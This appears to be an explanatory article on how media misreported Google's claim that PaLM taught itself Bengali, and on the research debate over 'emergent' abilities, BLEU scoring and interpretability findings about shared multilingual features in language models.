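As the story spread, some outlets attributed Pelley's sentence to Pichai and misidentified the system as Bard. Analytics India Magazine made both mistakes. The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla*, published in Bangladesh, made them in such similar wording that it was probably a rewrite of the Indian article. Young, in The Post Millennial, also wrote that Pichai said Bard had learned to translate Bengali without a programmer teaching it.

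Other versions attributed the claim to Manyika. Asia News Network's *Google’s AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023), a story from Dhaka's Daily Star, said that he had reported this himself and that many experts at Google were baffled. It also said that Bard had learned the language from a single prompt in English, but the program was PaLM and the prompts on screen were in Bengali. Even a Fox News article about the critics said that Manyika had claimed the AI learned Bengali without significant prior input.

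Several of these articles also reported the correction. The Business Standard described Mitchell's evidence halfway through its article, although that evidence showed the headline to be false. Asia News Network said directly below its headline that the claim was untrue. However, its correction said that Bard had already been trained on Bengali, while The Business Standard's named PaLM. Readers who believed Asia News Network's correction would still think the story was about Google's chatbot.

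The clip went viral again at the start of February 2026, during an argument about whether AI systems might be sentient. Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post, had opened the month before. NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI, Sundar Pichai's Comment On Models "Unexpected Capabilities"* (2026) again wrongly credited the Bengali example to Pichai, but its account of the training was more accurate than the one CBS had broadcast. It said that the model had not been "specifically trained for the task" of translation, and explained that Google had already trained it on a huge collection of text in many languages.

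## Were "emergent" and "black box" fair descriptions?

Pelley used "emergent properties" for skills that AI systems teach themselves and that nobody expected them to have. This mixes up two ideas, since developers may well expect a skill they never trained a system for. AI researchers had given "emergent" a narrower meaning that depends on model size.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The narrower meaning came largely from Google's own researchers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near the level of guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models alone. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion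 parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion.

Nobody has shown that PaLM's Bengali fits this definition. Google had built smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but neither Pichai in 2022 nor CBS in 2023 showed how well they handled Bengali. The nearest evidence is from Bengali-to-English translation, where Briakou and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.8 BLEU and the full PaLM scored 35.4. But the smaller model was also trained on much less text, and results from two models can't show whether an ability appeared suddenly or gradually.

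Nor was it entirely a skill that nobody had trained PaLM for, given the translations in its training data.

Whether the skill was unexpected depends on what a person knew beforehand. By 2022 researchers knew that language models could translate. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a 2022 report of a sudden improvement in translation from French into English. Someone who knew this, and knew that PaLM's training data included Bengali, should have expected it to translate some Bengali, though perhaps they could not have predicted how well.

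### How a score can create a jump

Twelve days after the broadcast, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

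| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but someone who looked only at the last column would think it had learned almost nothing and then suddenly mastered the task. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but they found much the same pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. Performance on the longer problems jumped when they counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also set more problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which earlier tests had too few problems to detect.

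They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues could not test PaLM, because Google kept it private, and they did not rule out that some abilities really do appear suddenly. But their argument matters for translation, because BLEU is one of the scores they say can exaggerate a change. It multiplies the results for runs of one to four words, so a complete failure at any length brings the score to zero. Even a perfect three-word translation scores zero, since it has no run of four words. The gap between 5.8 and 35.4 may therefore overstate how much more Bengali the larger model knew.

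Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, disagreed. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he replied that for many tasks only the exact answer matters. If someone asks for 15 plus 23, an answer of 37 is of little use, even though it is close to 38. This argument works well for arithmetic but is weaker for translation, where a sentence with one wrong word is often still useful. Wei also gave examples in which the jump in performance remained when partial credit was given, including a task that converts phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

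Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, argued in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the abilities were still unpredictable in practice, because the Stanford researchers had not explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when.

### Where the debate stands

Later experiments partly support each side. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang examined two collections of models, one with 1,186 and the other with 4,569. Sun and Wang found gradual, uneven changes on all twelve tests and no sharp jumps.

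Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained over 200 copies of a small model at each size, each from a different random starting point. Near the critical size, some copies learned the task and others failed, with few in between. A single series of models can therefore show a real jump even though the chance of success rises smoothly with size.

Gu and colleagues (2025) report the result most relevant to Bengali. They mixed a small amount of text full of facts into a large amount of web text. When the factual text made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Larger models could learn from a smaller share. The facts came from invented biographies, so the result may not apply to languages, but it suggests how a large model could learn a language that made up 0.026% of its training data when a small model could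 not.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think test scores can't settle the question. (Melanie Mitchell had called the CBS report a case study in how not to cover AI.) In physics, they argue, a property is emergent when a simpler description of a system is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can describe how water flows without following each molecule. To call a model's ability emergent, researchers would similarly need to find a compact mechanism inside the model that explains it.

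Krakauer and colleagues are especially cautious about language models because the models absorb so much from their training text. If training has in effect programmed a behaviour into a model, they "would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". By this standard, the translations in PaLM's training data weaken the case for calling its Bengali emergent, though evidence that the model represented meaning in a form shared by several languages would strengthen it.

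The field has not adopted their definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists translation from a few examples as an emergent ability, though it notes the dispute over whether such abilities appear suddenly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

Google's spokesperson used "emergent" to describe PaLM much as many researchers use the term. Pelley's statement that AI systems were "teaching themselves" is harder to defend, because it leaves out the text they learned from.

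### Two kinds of ignorance

Pichai's use of "black box" was fair. The term means a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they don't understand well. An engineer can look up every one of PaLM's 540 billion parameters and still be unable to say why it produced a particular word. Two years later, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) made a similar point about Anthropic's own models, saying their strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

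But nobody needs to understand a model's inner workings to know what its developers trained it on. Google had already counted the Bengali text, and its researchers later found the translations without looking inside the model. By putting Pichai's remark straight after Manyika's, CBS made a question that Google could answer seem unanswerable.

It is harder to work out which parts of the training data produce which abilities. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, Margaret Mitchell said there was "no well-developed, mature science analyzing how inputs affect outputs" (Mitchell, 2024, *Oversight of AI*). She proposed controlled experiments that vary the training data and observe how the model's behaviour changes, and repeating them as models grow. Briakou and colleagues had done something like this when they removed translations from the data, though only with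 models far smaller than PaLM.

Mitchell also asked for research grants and for rules requiring companies to document their training data. She suggested that companies that could not publish the details could disclose them in confidence to independent parties.

She returned to Bengali in an appendix, where she wrote that the media and "corporate comms" had misled the public into believing that a system could "magically translate English to Bengali, without ever having seen Bengali". In a footnote she doubted Google's claim that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences in the two languages. Google's own researchers had shown the year before that the model had seen such sentences.

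Mitchell was too confident when she told the senators that researchers agree a model can learn anything in its training data. The experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that a small model can miss material that makes up too little of its training data. PaLM's ability is much less mysterious once we know that its data included Bengali, but nobody could have used that fact to predict how good its translations would be.

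### The human mind

Pichai qualified his black box remark by adding that understanding improves over time. When Pelley asked how Bard could write a moving story if it was only predicting words, Pichai said there were "two views". Some people think these systems just repeat what they have seen online, while others think they show emergent properties such as creativity, reasoning and planning. He did not choose between them, and said people should approach the question with humility.

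Translation fits neither view very well. Berti and colleagues describe a study of the Pythia family of models in which the larger models' translations contained more word sequences that were not in the training data, so the models were not simply copying text. But a model can produce new sentences and still have learned to translate from human translations.

The exchange that annoyed Emily Bender most came between these two answers. Pelley asked about turning the system loose on society, and Pichai replied that nobody fully understands the human mind either.

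AIwire reported that Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand". Pelley had asked about a company's decision to release a product, and people are not products that companies decide to release. She thought the comparison invited viewers to see Bard as something like a person, whose behaviour they would have to tolerate or patiently improve. In a passage quoted by Fox News, she wrote that people who promote AI do this either to "evade accountability" or to sell their system as "some mysterious, magical, autonomous being".

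In Pichai's defence, he was unusually candid in admitting to a national audience that his company did not fully understand a new product he was promoting. His comparison with the human mind also makes some sense. Patients trust surgeons without knowing how a surgeon's brain works, because they can rely on qualifications, supervision and a record of past operations.

But that argument works only if Google had comparable evidence about Bard. Elsewhere in the programme, Pichai said that Google had released Bard as a limited experiment and was holding back more advanced versions for testing. He would have answered Pelley better by repeating this and saying what the tests had found. Bender was right that he had not answered the question, though she could not know that he meant to avoid responsibility.

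The comparison also fails in a way that matters for the Bengali claim, because Google can search all the text a model was trained on and train another model with part of it removed, which nobody can do with a person. Anthropic also compares models with brains, but it does so to argue for looking inside them, since talking to a model reveals only a limited amount.

### What researchers have found inside

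Anthropic asked one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts, became active for smallness and for opposites. These triggered a feature for largeness, and the model then put the answer into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

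If PaLM worked in a similar way, this would help explain how it could answer a question in Bengali about New York pizza using facts that were probably in its English training text.

This sharing does not seem to depend on English dominating the data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a shared stage in the middle of models trained on different mixtures of languages. It also gives some reasons why models do worse outside English. The software that divides text into tokens favours English, so the early layers have to do more work to piece other languages' words back together, and the features that produce words in those languages at the end are weaker. PaLM's tendency to answer in the wrong language under a plain prompt may have been a failure at this last stage, but nobody appears to have tested this.

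Two papers from 2026 studied translation more directly. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, and found that largely the same heads mattered most for translation across language pairs. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* studied Gemma 2, a small Google model, and identified a single feature that works like a switch for translation. Strengthening it made the model more likely to translate, across many language pairs, and removing it usually made the translations worse. A few examples in PaLM's prompt may have activated something similar.

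These shared mechanisms are the kind of evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, but the sharing has limits. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The models reused some of the same parts, but unevenly, and mainly between languages that mark this agreement. Most of the other features that *Recurrence Is Not Enough* tested had appeared in several languages but did not work the same way across them.

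The tools have problems too. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that some methods for finding features also find them in untrained models, and give different results from one training run to the next. Anthropic said its own method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

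Nobody appears to have studied PaLM's Bengali in this way, and outside researchers can't, because Google has not released the model's parameters. Even in models they can inspect, researchers have had more success finding the parts that translate than working out which training sentences produced them.
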